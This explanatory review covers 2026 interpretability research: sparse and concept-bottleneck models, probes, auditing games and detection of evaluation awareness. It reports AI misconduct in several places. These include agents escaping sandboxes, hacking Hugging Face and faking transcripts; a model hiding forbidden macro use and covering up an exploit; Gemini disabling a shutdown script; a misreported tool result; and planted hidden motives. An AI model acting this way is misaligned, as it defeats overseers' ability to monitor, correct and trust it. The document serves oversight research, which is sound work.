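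Gao and colleagues studied three circuits by hand. They chose circuits that looked simple, but each still took about a day of work. In harder tasks, some concepts remained spread over several nodes. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) examined an even smaller unit, the single weight, and found that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in sparse models were interpretable on their own, far more than in ordinary models.

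A sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much compute, in both training and use, as an ordinary model of similar ability. Gao and colleagues expect improvements but doubt that sparse models will ever approach the efficiency of ordinary ones. They also haven't found a way to scale beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the circuits readable.

They therefore tried to connect a sparse model to an ordinary one that was already trained. They trained the sparse model together with "bridges", which translate activations between the two models at each layer. During training, they also ran hybrids that switch from one model to the other partway through, and pushed the hybrids' output to match the ordinary model's.

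In a test with two four-layer models, one sparse and one ordinary, researchers found the number in the sparse model that represented the type of quotation mark and changed it from double to single. They then used a bridge to translate this change and applied it to the ordinary model, which became much more likely to write a single mark. A similar edit, to whether a line of code should end in a colon, had a weaker effect. Some edits therefore carry over, but the ordinary model could still compute the answer differently from the sparse one, which is also the main worry about transcoders.

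### Routing predictions through named concepts

A concept bottleneck makes the last step of a network readable and leaves most of the network unchanged. Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* (2026) introduced the largest language model of this kind, with about 8 billion parameters. The model is a diffusion model, which learns to fill in masked tokens and can write several at once.

Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, describe how it works. Just before the final readout, a concept module splits the activation h into three parts:

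h = (k₁K₁ + k₂K₂ + …) + (u₁U₁ + u₂U₂ + …) + ε

Each K is the direction of a named concept, such as "Risk and Danger", and each k is a number from 0 to 1 for how active that concept is. The U's are directions for concepts that have no name in advance, and ε is whatever remains. The readout only multiplies and adds, so every word's score is an exact sum of the contributions from these terms. For example, if "Risk and Danger" would add 4 to the score of "diversify" at full activation, it adds 2 at an activation of 0.5, and removing it lowers the score by 2.

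To get the concept names, the researchers extracted hundreds of millions of tags from documents and merged them into 33,732. A smaller model then labelled about 11 billion passages of training text, and Steerling learned to predict both the text and those labels. The model also has about 101,000 unnamed concepts. Guide Labs' *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* explains that researchers identify these from the words their directions make more likely. This happens after training, as the labelling of SAE features does.

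*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* measures how much of a prediction goes through concepts:

concept share = (|named part| + |unnamed part|) ÷ (|named part| + |unnamed part| + |remainder|)

The concept share averages 87.6%, but it counts both named and unnamed concepts, so the named ones may account for much less of a prediction. If named concepts contributed 1, unnamed concepts 7 and the remainder 1, the concept share would be 89%, although named concepts made up only a ninth of the total. Training also teaches the unnamed concepts to reproduce whatever the named ones miss, which raises the share without making the model rely on named concepts.

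The exact sum also covers only the last step. It can show that "Risk and Danger" made "diversify" more likely, but not why the earlier layers activated that concept. Madsen and colleagues say they don't claim the whole model is understandable.

The concepts in *Steerling-8B* affect its output because they are terms in the sum. This answers a concern, raised in a forum post about the release, that training on concept labels could make the model look interpretable without the concepts affecting its decisions. A more likely problem is leakage, where a concept carries information that its name leaves out. In the paper's example, a "sports" concept might also contain information about gender, which would make the label misleading even though the arithmetic was still right. To limit leakage, the researchers used the correct labels in place of the model's own concept predictions during part of training.

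On seven benchmarks, Steerling did slightly better than two models from 2023 and clearly worse than later ones of similar size:

| Model | Average score | General knowledge (MMLU) |
|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 51.6 | 46.4 |
| Llama 2 7B | 48.2 | 45.9 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 49.3 | 48.2 |
| Llama 3 8B | 60.0 | 65.4 |
| Gemma 1 7B | 60.4 | 64.3 |
| LLaDA 8B | 61.8 | 65.9 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 67.3 | 63.7 |

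The other models all used 2 to 16 times as much compute in training. None of them is close to the best models of 2026.

### What Steerling's explanations are good for

Guide Labs advertises that Steerling can trace its output to training data. The method converts part of the output into a list of numbers and retrieves the training passages with the most similar lists. Madsen and colleagues state that this measures similarity, not causal influence. But the company's marketing in *Alignment Without Retraining* (2026) refers to training documents that "shaped" an output, a causal claim that a similarity search can't establish. Guide Labs' released code doesn't directly support the search, so outsiders can't use it to check the results. The company offers the feature on Clarity, a platform that was invitation-only when it launched in June 2026.

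If the named concepts drive the output, changing them should change what the model writes. In the company's own first tests, steering made the chosen concept appear more often but damaged the writing, and many less common concepts never became active at any strength. The researchers then trained the model to respond to steering, and its combined score for concept and quality rose from 1.02 to 1.15 out of 2. Simply describing the concept in the prompt had scored 1.16 on the earlier version.

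There have been few outside tests. In *Interpretability without actionability*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave Steerling 400 medical cases, and it recognized 51 of the 144 that needed urgent attention. They then changed the 20 concepts most associated with each kind of emergency. On the cases written by a doctor, the best of their main settings corrected 17 of 85 missed emergencies but made 25 of 47 correct answers wrong. Changing random concepts did about as well, correcting 26 missed emergencies and making 29 correct answers wrong.

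This was a hard test for Steerling. The released version was a base model, and its concepts cover many topics, although Basu and colleagues believed they were all medical. The researchers also set concept activations directly, while the company's steering method adds a concept's direction in earlier layers. Still, the result suggests that an exact breakdown of each word's score is not enough to correct a medical judgement.

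*Comparing Explanations is Not Enough, Explain the Change* (2026) instead used the breakdown to help explain why Steerling became more overconfident when the prompt included examples that encouraged action. The concepts whose contributions changed most were mainly about procedures and general reasoning, not medicine. This is a plausible lead, but showing that those concepts caused the overconfidence would require intervening on them.

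### Training a model to keep facts readable

A natural language autoencoder can make false claims about an activation with little loss in its score. A probe could check those claims, but only if the activation contains the relevant facts in a form the probe can read. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Hiskias Dingeto, July 2026) proposes RECAP, a method that trains the model itself to keep chosen facts readable.

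During training, simple classifiers read the activation at one layer and predict chosen facts, such as whether a particular word appeared recently. The model and the classifiers train together on one loss:

loss = error in predicting text + w × error in predicting the chosen facts

Here w is the weight given to the facts. The model and the classifiers could adapt to each other in ways that no other classifier can read, so Dingeto tests the result with newly trained probes.

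The first experiments used artificial stories in which every fact was known. New probes read the chosen facts perfectly, and new autoencoders described them truthfully almost every time. Dingeto then continued the training of Pythia-160M, a small open model, with different numbers of chosen words:

| Chosen words | Probe score (0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect) | Increase in loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.77–0.80 | – |
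| 64 | 0.97–0.99 | 0.010 |
| 512 | 0.97–0.99 | 0.14–0.20 |

An increase of 0.010 means the model typically gives the correct next token about 1% less probability, which was too small to distinguish from zero. An increase of 0.20 means about 18% less, which is a serious drop.

Autoencoders trained on the modified Pythia were still unreliable. Only 44% of the words they named had appeared in the text, compared with 6% for the unmodified model. But a probe could now catch 93% of the false claims, and 87% of its warnings were correct. The probe also worked well when Dingeto replaced true words with false ones chosen to keep the autoencoder's score high.

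This protection covers only the chosen facts and fades within a few hundred steps of fine-tuning unless the developer keeps training the classifiers. A bigger limitation is that RECAP shows what information an activation stores, but not whether the model uses it. Altering the activation at that layer barely changed Pythia's behaviour, so a model could store accurate information at the monitored layer and make its decisions elsewhere. The method also needs correct answers to train on, which nobody has for a hidden goal.

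### Must a readable model be a weaker one?

The amount of compute these designs need depends on how much they reveal. Weight sparsity aims to make every step of a circuit readable, and it needs so much compute that it is clearly impractical for now. Steerling reveals only the last step and RECAP only some chosen facts, so they can use much less.

Steerling's benchmark scores don't show how much its concepts hurt performance, because it also differs from the other models in its data, compute and use of diffusion. A better test is to train matching models with and without a concept module. Madsen and colleagues did this with small models and found a modest shift in how performance improved with compute, but no loss that grew with scale. The module takes up 89% of a model with 10 million parameters but only 4% of Steerling.

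However, the largest of these smaller models used only about 1/250 of Steerling's compute. Steerling's loss was 2.72, slightly worse than the 2.61 predicted from the smaller models. Concepts could plausibly still add little to the loss in larger models, but nobody has compared matching models with and without them at that scale.

Even if fully readable models always lag behind, researchers could learn about stronger models from them. Gao and colleagues hope to build sparse models as capable as GPT-3, OpenAI's model from 2020, and look for circuit patterns that also occur in frontier models. They also suggest using bridges to study a narrow kind of behaviour, such as refusal or deception. The bracket mistake supports the idea that sparse models can help explain others, since researchers correctly predicted from a sparse model's circuit how ordinary models would fail. But the sparse and ordinary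 models were about equally capable, and the task was trivial. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that more capable models may do complex tasks in ways that have no simple description.

### Training against a tool can spoil it

Penalizing a model whenever a probe detects deception could make the model less deceptive, but it could also lead the model to represent deception in a direction the probe doesn't measure. Penalizing a model's written reasoning carries the same risk.

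Dingeto's experiments show that training meant to make a model more readable can break the tools used to read it. One method trained the model's activations to resemble an autoencoder's reconstructions of them. This removed facts that probes had been able to read, but the model predicted text as well as before, so the usual measure of performance did not reveal the loss. Ordinary training can also make probes outdated. Within 1,500 further steps, old probes did little better than chance, though a simple correction restored them.

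Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI* argues that developers should use interpretability tools in training to choose what a model learns from each example. For instance, a model trained on maths solutions written in pirate slang learns both the maths and the slang. SAE features can show which parts of a training update concern pirates, but deleting those parts fails because the model finds another way to learn the slang. Goodfire therefore looks for methods that don't work against what training pushes the model to learn, a principle it calls "not fighting backprop".

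Its main example is a probe for hallucinations, which are false statements a model makes up. The probe's readings serve as rewards in reinforcement learning, but the probe runs on a frozen copy of the model, so the model in training can't avoid detection by rearranging its own activations and has to change what it writes. According to Goodfire, this reduced hallucinations and kept working over billions of tokens of training. The probe also still worked on the trained model's own activations.

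This is encouraging, but it concerns one behaviour, and Goodfire's business depends on such methods. The model could also learn to write falsehoods that the frozen copy doesn't detect.

Using interpretability in training may also make it less useful as an independent test of the finished model, which is how Amodei hopes to use it. Goodfire suggests training with one set of tools and testing with another. That would help only if the two sets fail in different ways. Two probes that detect the same information in the same form could both miss it if training changes how the model represents that information.

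## Using the tools to investigate frontier models

An independent test of a finished model is worth running only if an investigator can learn something from it that the model's transcripts don't show. Transcripts contain the prompts, written reasoning, actions and answers. Another model can read them with little effort, and they are often all an investigator has.

In July 2026, AI agents running a cybersecurity benchmark at OpenAI escaped from their isolated test environments and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Two outside organizations, METR and Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI working out what had happened. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) points out that their evidence consisted of about 1,300 transcripts and the agents' message board, and that the word "activation" never appears in METR's 91-page report.

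The transcripts were hard to trust because the agents, believing that a scorer would read them, had looked for ways to fake, edit or delete them. METR found successful but minor fakery in roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, and could not rule out better attempts that it had missed. Activations would have been a second source of evidence, but METR could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI said its own researchers couldn't either. Monitoring the text might still have been enough. According to OpenAI, the system it now uses to monitor written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in.

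As far as the published reports show, nobody examined the model's internal activity, so it is unknown what that would have added. To find out what their tools can add, researchers test them on models whose hidden properties they already know.

### Hunting for a planted motive

In an auditing game, researchers give a model a hidden flaw, and an investigator who doesn't know what it is tries to find it. Because the researchers know the answer, they can score the investigator's report.

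Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that other Anthropic researchers had trained to please its graders. Its training data included invented documents about a fictional University of Oxford paper, which claimed that the reward models used to grade AI answers share 52 odd preferences, such as favoring recipes with chocolate and penalizing advice to see a doctor. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of these preferences and to hide why. These seemingly unrelated habits share a single motive, which is to do whatever the model believes reward models score highly.

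The auditor was an AI agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.6. It could talk to the model and, depending on the version of the game, search its training data or read its activations with a sparse autoencoder (SAE) or a natural language autoencoder (NLA). It then wrote a report, which Claude Opus 4.6 graded. To win, the auditor had to establish that the model knew about reward-model biases as a documented phenomenon, not just list the model's odd habits. The researchers had revised the grading rules to give credit for evidence of this knowledge from the model's internal activity, which an auditor limited to conversation can't provide.

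In a typical success, the auditor got the model to put chocolate in a recipe, applied the NLA to the whole reply, and found explanations that described the habit as a known bias of reward models. The SAE revealed a feature for chocolate in recipes, but nothing that connected this habit to the others.

Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that auditors with an NLA won 12% to 15% of the time without access to the training data that had implanted the motive. Auditors without an NLA won less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools.

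This is good evidence that activations can reveal a motive that rarely comes out in conversation. In earlier versions of the game, tools had helped mainly by leading the auditor to the incriminating documents, but a real flaw may not come from any particular document. When the auditor could search only the pretraining data, it found the invented documents almost immediately and the NLA didn't help.

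The low rate is a serious problem, though, for someone deciding whether to release a model. Suppose a developer thinks there is an even chance that a model has a flaw like this one. If an auditor finds the flaw only 12% of the time, and never reports a flaw that isn't there, a model with the flaw still gets a clean report 88% of the time. After one clean report, the chance that the model has the flaw is still 0.88 ÷ 1.88, or about 47%.

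Repeating the audit ten times independently would raise the chance of at least one win to 72%, compared with 26% for an auditor that wins 3% of the time. This would help less than it seems, because the developer would have ten reports, most of them wrong, and no known answer to check them against.

The setup also favoured the NLA because the researchers trained it at a layer where earlier work had already located a feature for reward-model bias. A real auditor wouldn't know which layer to choose, and explanations from NLAs trained at a later layer mentioned individual habits but not reward models. The NLA also started as a copy of the flawed model, so it had already learned the contents of the fake Oxford paper. An auditor would build an NLA the same way, but some explanations may have come from what the copy had already learned rather than from what the model was computing at that moment.

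Finding a single planted flaw is a narrow test. Anthropic calls the game a toy model of misalignment and interprets the results cautiously.

### Does the model recognize a test?

Developers already rely on readings of a model's internals to detect evaluation awareness, which is when the model recognizes that it is being tested, whether or not it says so. A model that behaves well only when it recognizes a test will look safer than it is.

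Anthropic ran into this problem with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, as Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind describes in his talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*. The model's rate of misaligned behaviour on Anthropic's existing tests unexpectedly fell to 0%, but the model had also become much better at recognizing the tests. When researchers subtracted a direction for evaluation awareness from its activations, the rate rose to about 8%.

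A model may also recognize a test without saying so. In one of Anthropic's simulations, the model learns that an engineer called Kyle is about to replace it and is having an affair, so it could blackmail him. In one transcript, Claude Opus 4.6 chose not to, and its reasoning never mentioned a test. But one of the NLA's explanations contained the words "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

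To measure how common this is, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took 50 random tokens from the model's responses in each transcript and used the NLA to explain the activation at each one. A grader model then checked every explanation for signs that Opus recognized a test, and one such explanation was enough to flag the whole transcript.

Anthropic reports that this method flagged 16% of transcripts from a test of destructive coding, which checks whether the model does things like deleting important files. Opus's output in that test never mentioned a suspicion of being tested. The method also flagged 26% of problems from SWE-bench Verified, a standard programming benchmark, but less than 1% of real conversations from users who had allowed Anthropic to train on their data. The rate was above 5% in ten of 16 evaluations, and in seven of those ten the model's output never mentioned such a suspicion.

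Two of the researchers graded 186 explanations by hand and agreed with the grader on 97% of them. That figure alone is not very reassuring, because if the grader wrongly flagged 3% of explanations at random, it would have a 78% chance (1 − 0.97⁵⁰) of at least one false flag in 50. The low rate on real conversations is better evidence, because it means that false flags must be far rarer than 3%, at least on ordinary text.

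Nobody can look up what Opus believed. The researchers instead made three changes that should make the belief more or less likely, and checked whether the measurement moved in the expected direction:

- **Real use instead of evaluations.** The rate was much lower in real conversations, as expected. In Anthropic's internal coding sessions, the method flagged 2 of 50 transcripts, and both turned out to be conversations about designing evaluations.
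- **Steering.** The researchers computed a direction from the difference between a prompt that told the model it was in a test and a matching prompt that didn't. On all six evaluations they tried, adding this direction raised the rate and subtracting it lowered the rate.
- **More realistic prompts.** Claude rewrote the prompts of eleven evaluations to look like real requests. A multiple-choice chemistry question, for example, became a message from someone who had just made a compound in the lab and wanted help identifying it. The rate fell or stayed the same on all eleven, though several of the differences were within the noise.

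An NLA that merely recognized the style of benchmark questions would also give lower rates for real conversations and realistic prompts. Steering leaves the prompt unchanged, but the NLA may then just be detecting the direction that the researchers added. Together, the three results make a reasonable case that the measurement tracks something like a belief. They don't show how strong the belief is, or that it affected what Opus did. Researchers would have to intervene to test its effect on behavior, as they did with Sonnet 4.5.

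Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend using the rates only for comparisons. A rate of 20% doesn't mean the model believes it is in a test a fifth of the time, and the choice of 50 tokens is arbitrary. On the blackmail test, the method flagged fewer transcripts than a search for openly stated suspicion did. The random tokens rarely fell on the passage where the model stated its suspicion, and even explanations of neighbouring tokens didn't mention it.

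Asking the model afterwards whether it had been in a test would take fewer resources. But the researchers point out that the question could prompt the model to connect clues it had not connected before, and that a deceptive model might lie. They accept that other methods, such as probes, might work just as well as an NLA.

### Can a good reader do just as well?

Investigators more often want to know why a model did a particular thing. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether reading activations helps answer this question and found no benefit. All four researchers had helped develop at least one of the tools they tested, so they had little reason to want this result.

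The researchers used the investigations in which an AI agent had edited prompts to isolate the causes of odd behaviour, such as Gemma's misreading of the function with parameters named "max" and "min". They turned the edits into claims that a given edit would change how often the behaviour occurred by at least 30 percentage points. They counted a claim as true if the measured change was at least 50 points and false if it was at most 15, and dropped the cases in between.

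Renaming the parameters, for instance, cut Gemma's error from 26 of 30 responses to 1 of 30, so that claim was true. The false claims were plausible too, because the agent had thought each of those edits worth trying. The researchers removed claims that were vague, hard to reproduce or based on edits that changed several things at once, which left 1,294 claims about Gemma 3 27B.

Claude Opus 4.8 then read each transcript and estimated the probability that the claim was true. In other runs, it could also call one tool up to five times. The score is the chance that a randomly chosen true claim gets a higher probability than a randomly chosen false one, so guessing scores 0.5 and perfect judgement scores 1. The researchers repeated the test with two other models as the predictor:

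| What the predictor had | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| Transcript and activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| Transcript and NLA | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| Transcript and SAE | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

No tool improved any predictor's score, and two made Gemini's much worse. Results for Qwen3-8B were similar. Allowing more tool calls didn't help, and neither did having Claude Fable 5 spend a night tuning the prompts and settings.

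The tools did affect the predictors' verdicts. The NLA changed Opus's verdict on about one claim in eight, usually to a prediction that the edit would make no difference. Opus's accuracy fell from 73% to 63% on true claims and rose from 74% to 81% on false ones, so the two effects roughly cancelled out.

In one example, a user asked about the goals that streamers set on Twitch, a video streaming site, without naming a channel. Gemma looked up the channel "xqc", a name it had copied from the default setting of an unrelated tool. The NLA's explanations mentioned famous streamers, and xqc is one, so Opus wrongly predicted that changing the default would make no difference. Opus had done better with the transcript alone, where the name appeared only in that setting.

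The NLA helped in another case, where Gemma had misinterpreted a piece of code as a trick to prevent compiler optimization. The NLA's explanations repeated that phrase without mentioning anything from the surrounding text. Opus correctly inferred that Gemma had memorized the association and would make the same mistake if given the code by itself.

The tools usually described the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but not the connection between them. The NLA output that Opus had read stated the cause for only three of the 479 true claims examined more closely.

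Karvonen and colleagues think this explains why the same tools do better in auditing games. A planted secret stands out because it is unrelated to the prompt, as when an explanation of a chocolate recipe mentions reward models. The cause of a natural behaviour, however, is usually visible in the prompt itself.

The predictors in this study could read activations but not change them, because an intervention would have come close to running the experiment they were supposed to predict. The result therefore doesn't count against steering or ablation. The researchers suggest that finding the connection between cause and behaviour may require access to the weights or circuits.

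Opus 4.8 is also much more capable than either model it was studying, so it could work out a lot from the text alone, as it did in the tests by Bazzani and Mossing. Internal readings might add more when the model under investigation is the most capable one available, because there is no stronger model to read its text. Nobody has run this comparison on a frontier model.

An investigator could also answer the study's questions without a tool. Each investigation cost about $1.90 in Opus fees, so anyone who can query a model can cheaply edit the prompt and see what happens. Tools are most valuable when no edit can settle the question, such as whether a model made a choice because it recognized a test but didn't say so. Karvonen and colleagues consider their result a bad sign for those harder cases, because the tools didn't help even where the answers could be checked.

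### System cards and misconduct

A system card is a developer's report on a new model's abilities and risks. For the system cards of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic used interpretability tools to look for unspoken awareness of being evaluated, reasoning about graders and unexpressed negative emotions. Nobody knows the right answers in these investigations, and Karvonen and colleagues note that Anthropic hedges most of its examples.

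Internal readings have often suggested a motive for behavior that was already visible in the transcript. For example, during training, Claude Mythos Preview used a macro in a script after being told not to, and set a variable called "No_macro_used" to true. The contradiction was visible in the script. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that the NLA's explanations described the variable as a way to mislead a grader, a purpose the model never mentioned.

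Bazzani and Mossing describe a more serious case, in which an early version of Mythos Preview devised an exploit to gain extra privileges on a computer and then removed the evidence. The NLA's explanations described this as an attempt to avoid detection and parts of the exploit as deliberately innocent-looking. NLAs also revealed apparent reasoning about a grader during the training of Claude Opus 4.8, even though neither the prompt nor the model's output mentioned grading.

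NLA explanations can also make a model's behavior look less sinister. When Opus 4.6 reported 491 although its tool had returned 492, the explanations mentioned deception only at the token where the model misreported the result. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues concluded that the model had noticed the discrepancy but had not planned to deceive anyone.

Someone might have guessed many of these explanations without a tool. Karvonen and colleagues described four behaviours from the NLA paper to two older Claude models, without giving the causes, and asked for five guesses at the cause each time. In one, Opus 4.6 kept giving the wrong answer to a maths problem even though its working led to the right one. The NLA research had traced this to a wrong answer memorized in training. For every behaviour, each model's first three guesses included the paper's explanation at least 60% of the time.

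The people who wrote the descriptions knew the causes, which may have made guessing easier. Even so, the result weakens the usual recommendation to use NLAs for generating hypotheses, since a language model can easily generate hypotheses. Choosing the right one is harder, and the tools didn't help with that on Gemma or Qwen. They may still be useful for searching many transcripts for things nobody thought to look for.

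By late 2026, Anthropic was also investigating misconduct that affected the outside world. Lindsey writes that Claude and other AI systems have directed cyber exploits at real people and systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. His team has worked hard to find the causes and explain them publicly, including those of an incident during cybersecurity testing by the UK AI Security Institute.

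According to Lindsey, these investigations often depend on what the model was "thinking" when it acted, or what in its context drove the decision. Activations may help answer the first question. The second is close to the one Karvonen and colleagues tested, so investigators would be wise to also rerun the model with edited prompts.

### Two laboratories change course

The largest interpretability teams have changed their goals because these tools have had mixed results. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's team announced that it was moving away from trying to reverse-engineer whole networks. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) proposed working directly on problems that matter for the safety of artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can match people at most intellectual work.

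The team wants each project to have a proxy task, a measurable test on today's models that stands in for the real goal. After spending much of 2024 on SAEs, it judged that it would have learned faster from practical tests than from trying to improve reconstruction scores. It also recommends trying the simplest method first, even if that doesn't involve looking inside the model.

In the team's example, Gemini 2.5 Pro was tested on maths problems in a computer terminal and learned that it would shut down before finishing them. The model sometimes disabled the shutdown script, even when the prompt asked it to allow the shutdown. Its written reasoning suggested that it did this because it was confused about which instruction took priority, although the behaviour looked like an attempt at self-preservation. The model always complied once the researchers made clear that shutdown came first, so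 they did not need to read its activations.

Introducing an interview with Nanda, Wiblin says Nanda thinks the most ambitious version of the field is probably dead and sees no path to deeply and reliably understanding what AI systems are thinking. Nanda's team still doesn't argue that all work toward that understanding should stop.

Anthropic described a similar change on 3 December 2026. Lindsey writes that the interpretability team had mainly pursued a long-term plan to understand networks fully by splitting them into readable parts and describing how the parts interact. Over the previous year, it shifted towards research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Its applied work now focuses on detecting misalignment that models don't put into words and on tracing the causes of unwanted behaviour. One reason is that models' written reasoning is becoming less informative.

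Anthropic continues to do basic research, and Lindsey's list of priorities includes the science of how models think and generalize. The team still hopes to learn how models work, but a complete account of the mechanism is no longer its first priority.

### The case for the ambitious goal

*The pragmatic interpretability trap*, a critique, describes the older research as a slow bet that real understanding will prove useful in ways nobody can specify in advance. It acknowledges that this bet is hard to argue for when powerful AI may arrive soon, but calls the pragmatic alternative "quietly broken".

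Nanda's team recognizes that proxy tasks can mislead researchers. A lie detector that catches only explicit admissions, such as "I should lie now", could score very well on a benchmark and miss a model that deceives strategically. Researchers who choose methods by their results on today's models may also overlook methods that would work better on later ones.

The auditing game suggests that partial tools can reveal a flaw, but a failed search with a weak tool is little evidence that a model is safe. To rule out a hidden motive, researchers would need to account for most of what drives a model's decisions. The activation tools in the study of prompt edits also failed to show how a cause led to a behaviour. Researchers who study circuits and weights are trying to find those connections.

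This is a reason to want complete understanding, but achieving it is still difficult. Attribution graphs work on only some prompts, and parameter decomposition has scaled only to tiny language models. Nick Cammarata's claim that neurons are more readable than people thought has made some researchers more hopeful. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reports that OpenAI has discussed buying or partnering with his employer, Goodfire, and that Altman was particularly interested in his work. That shows demand for the ambitious approach, but it isn't evidence that the approach will succeed.

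In 2025, Amodei set a public goal for interpretability to be able to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. Longterm Wiki, an online reference site, quotes the phrase as Anthropic's aim. The goal is vague because it doesn't define "reliably" or specify which problems count.

One way to check whether the target has been met would be to give auditors many models with different flaws and some with none, and withhold the training data. Even a loose reading of the target would require the auditors to find more than half of the flaws with few false accusations. In the game with Claude Haiku 3.5, auditors with an NLA found one planted motive at most 15% of the time. Newer tools may do better, but they would have to improve very quickly to meet the target on time.
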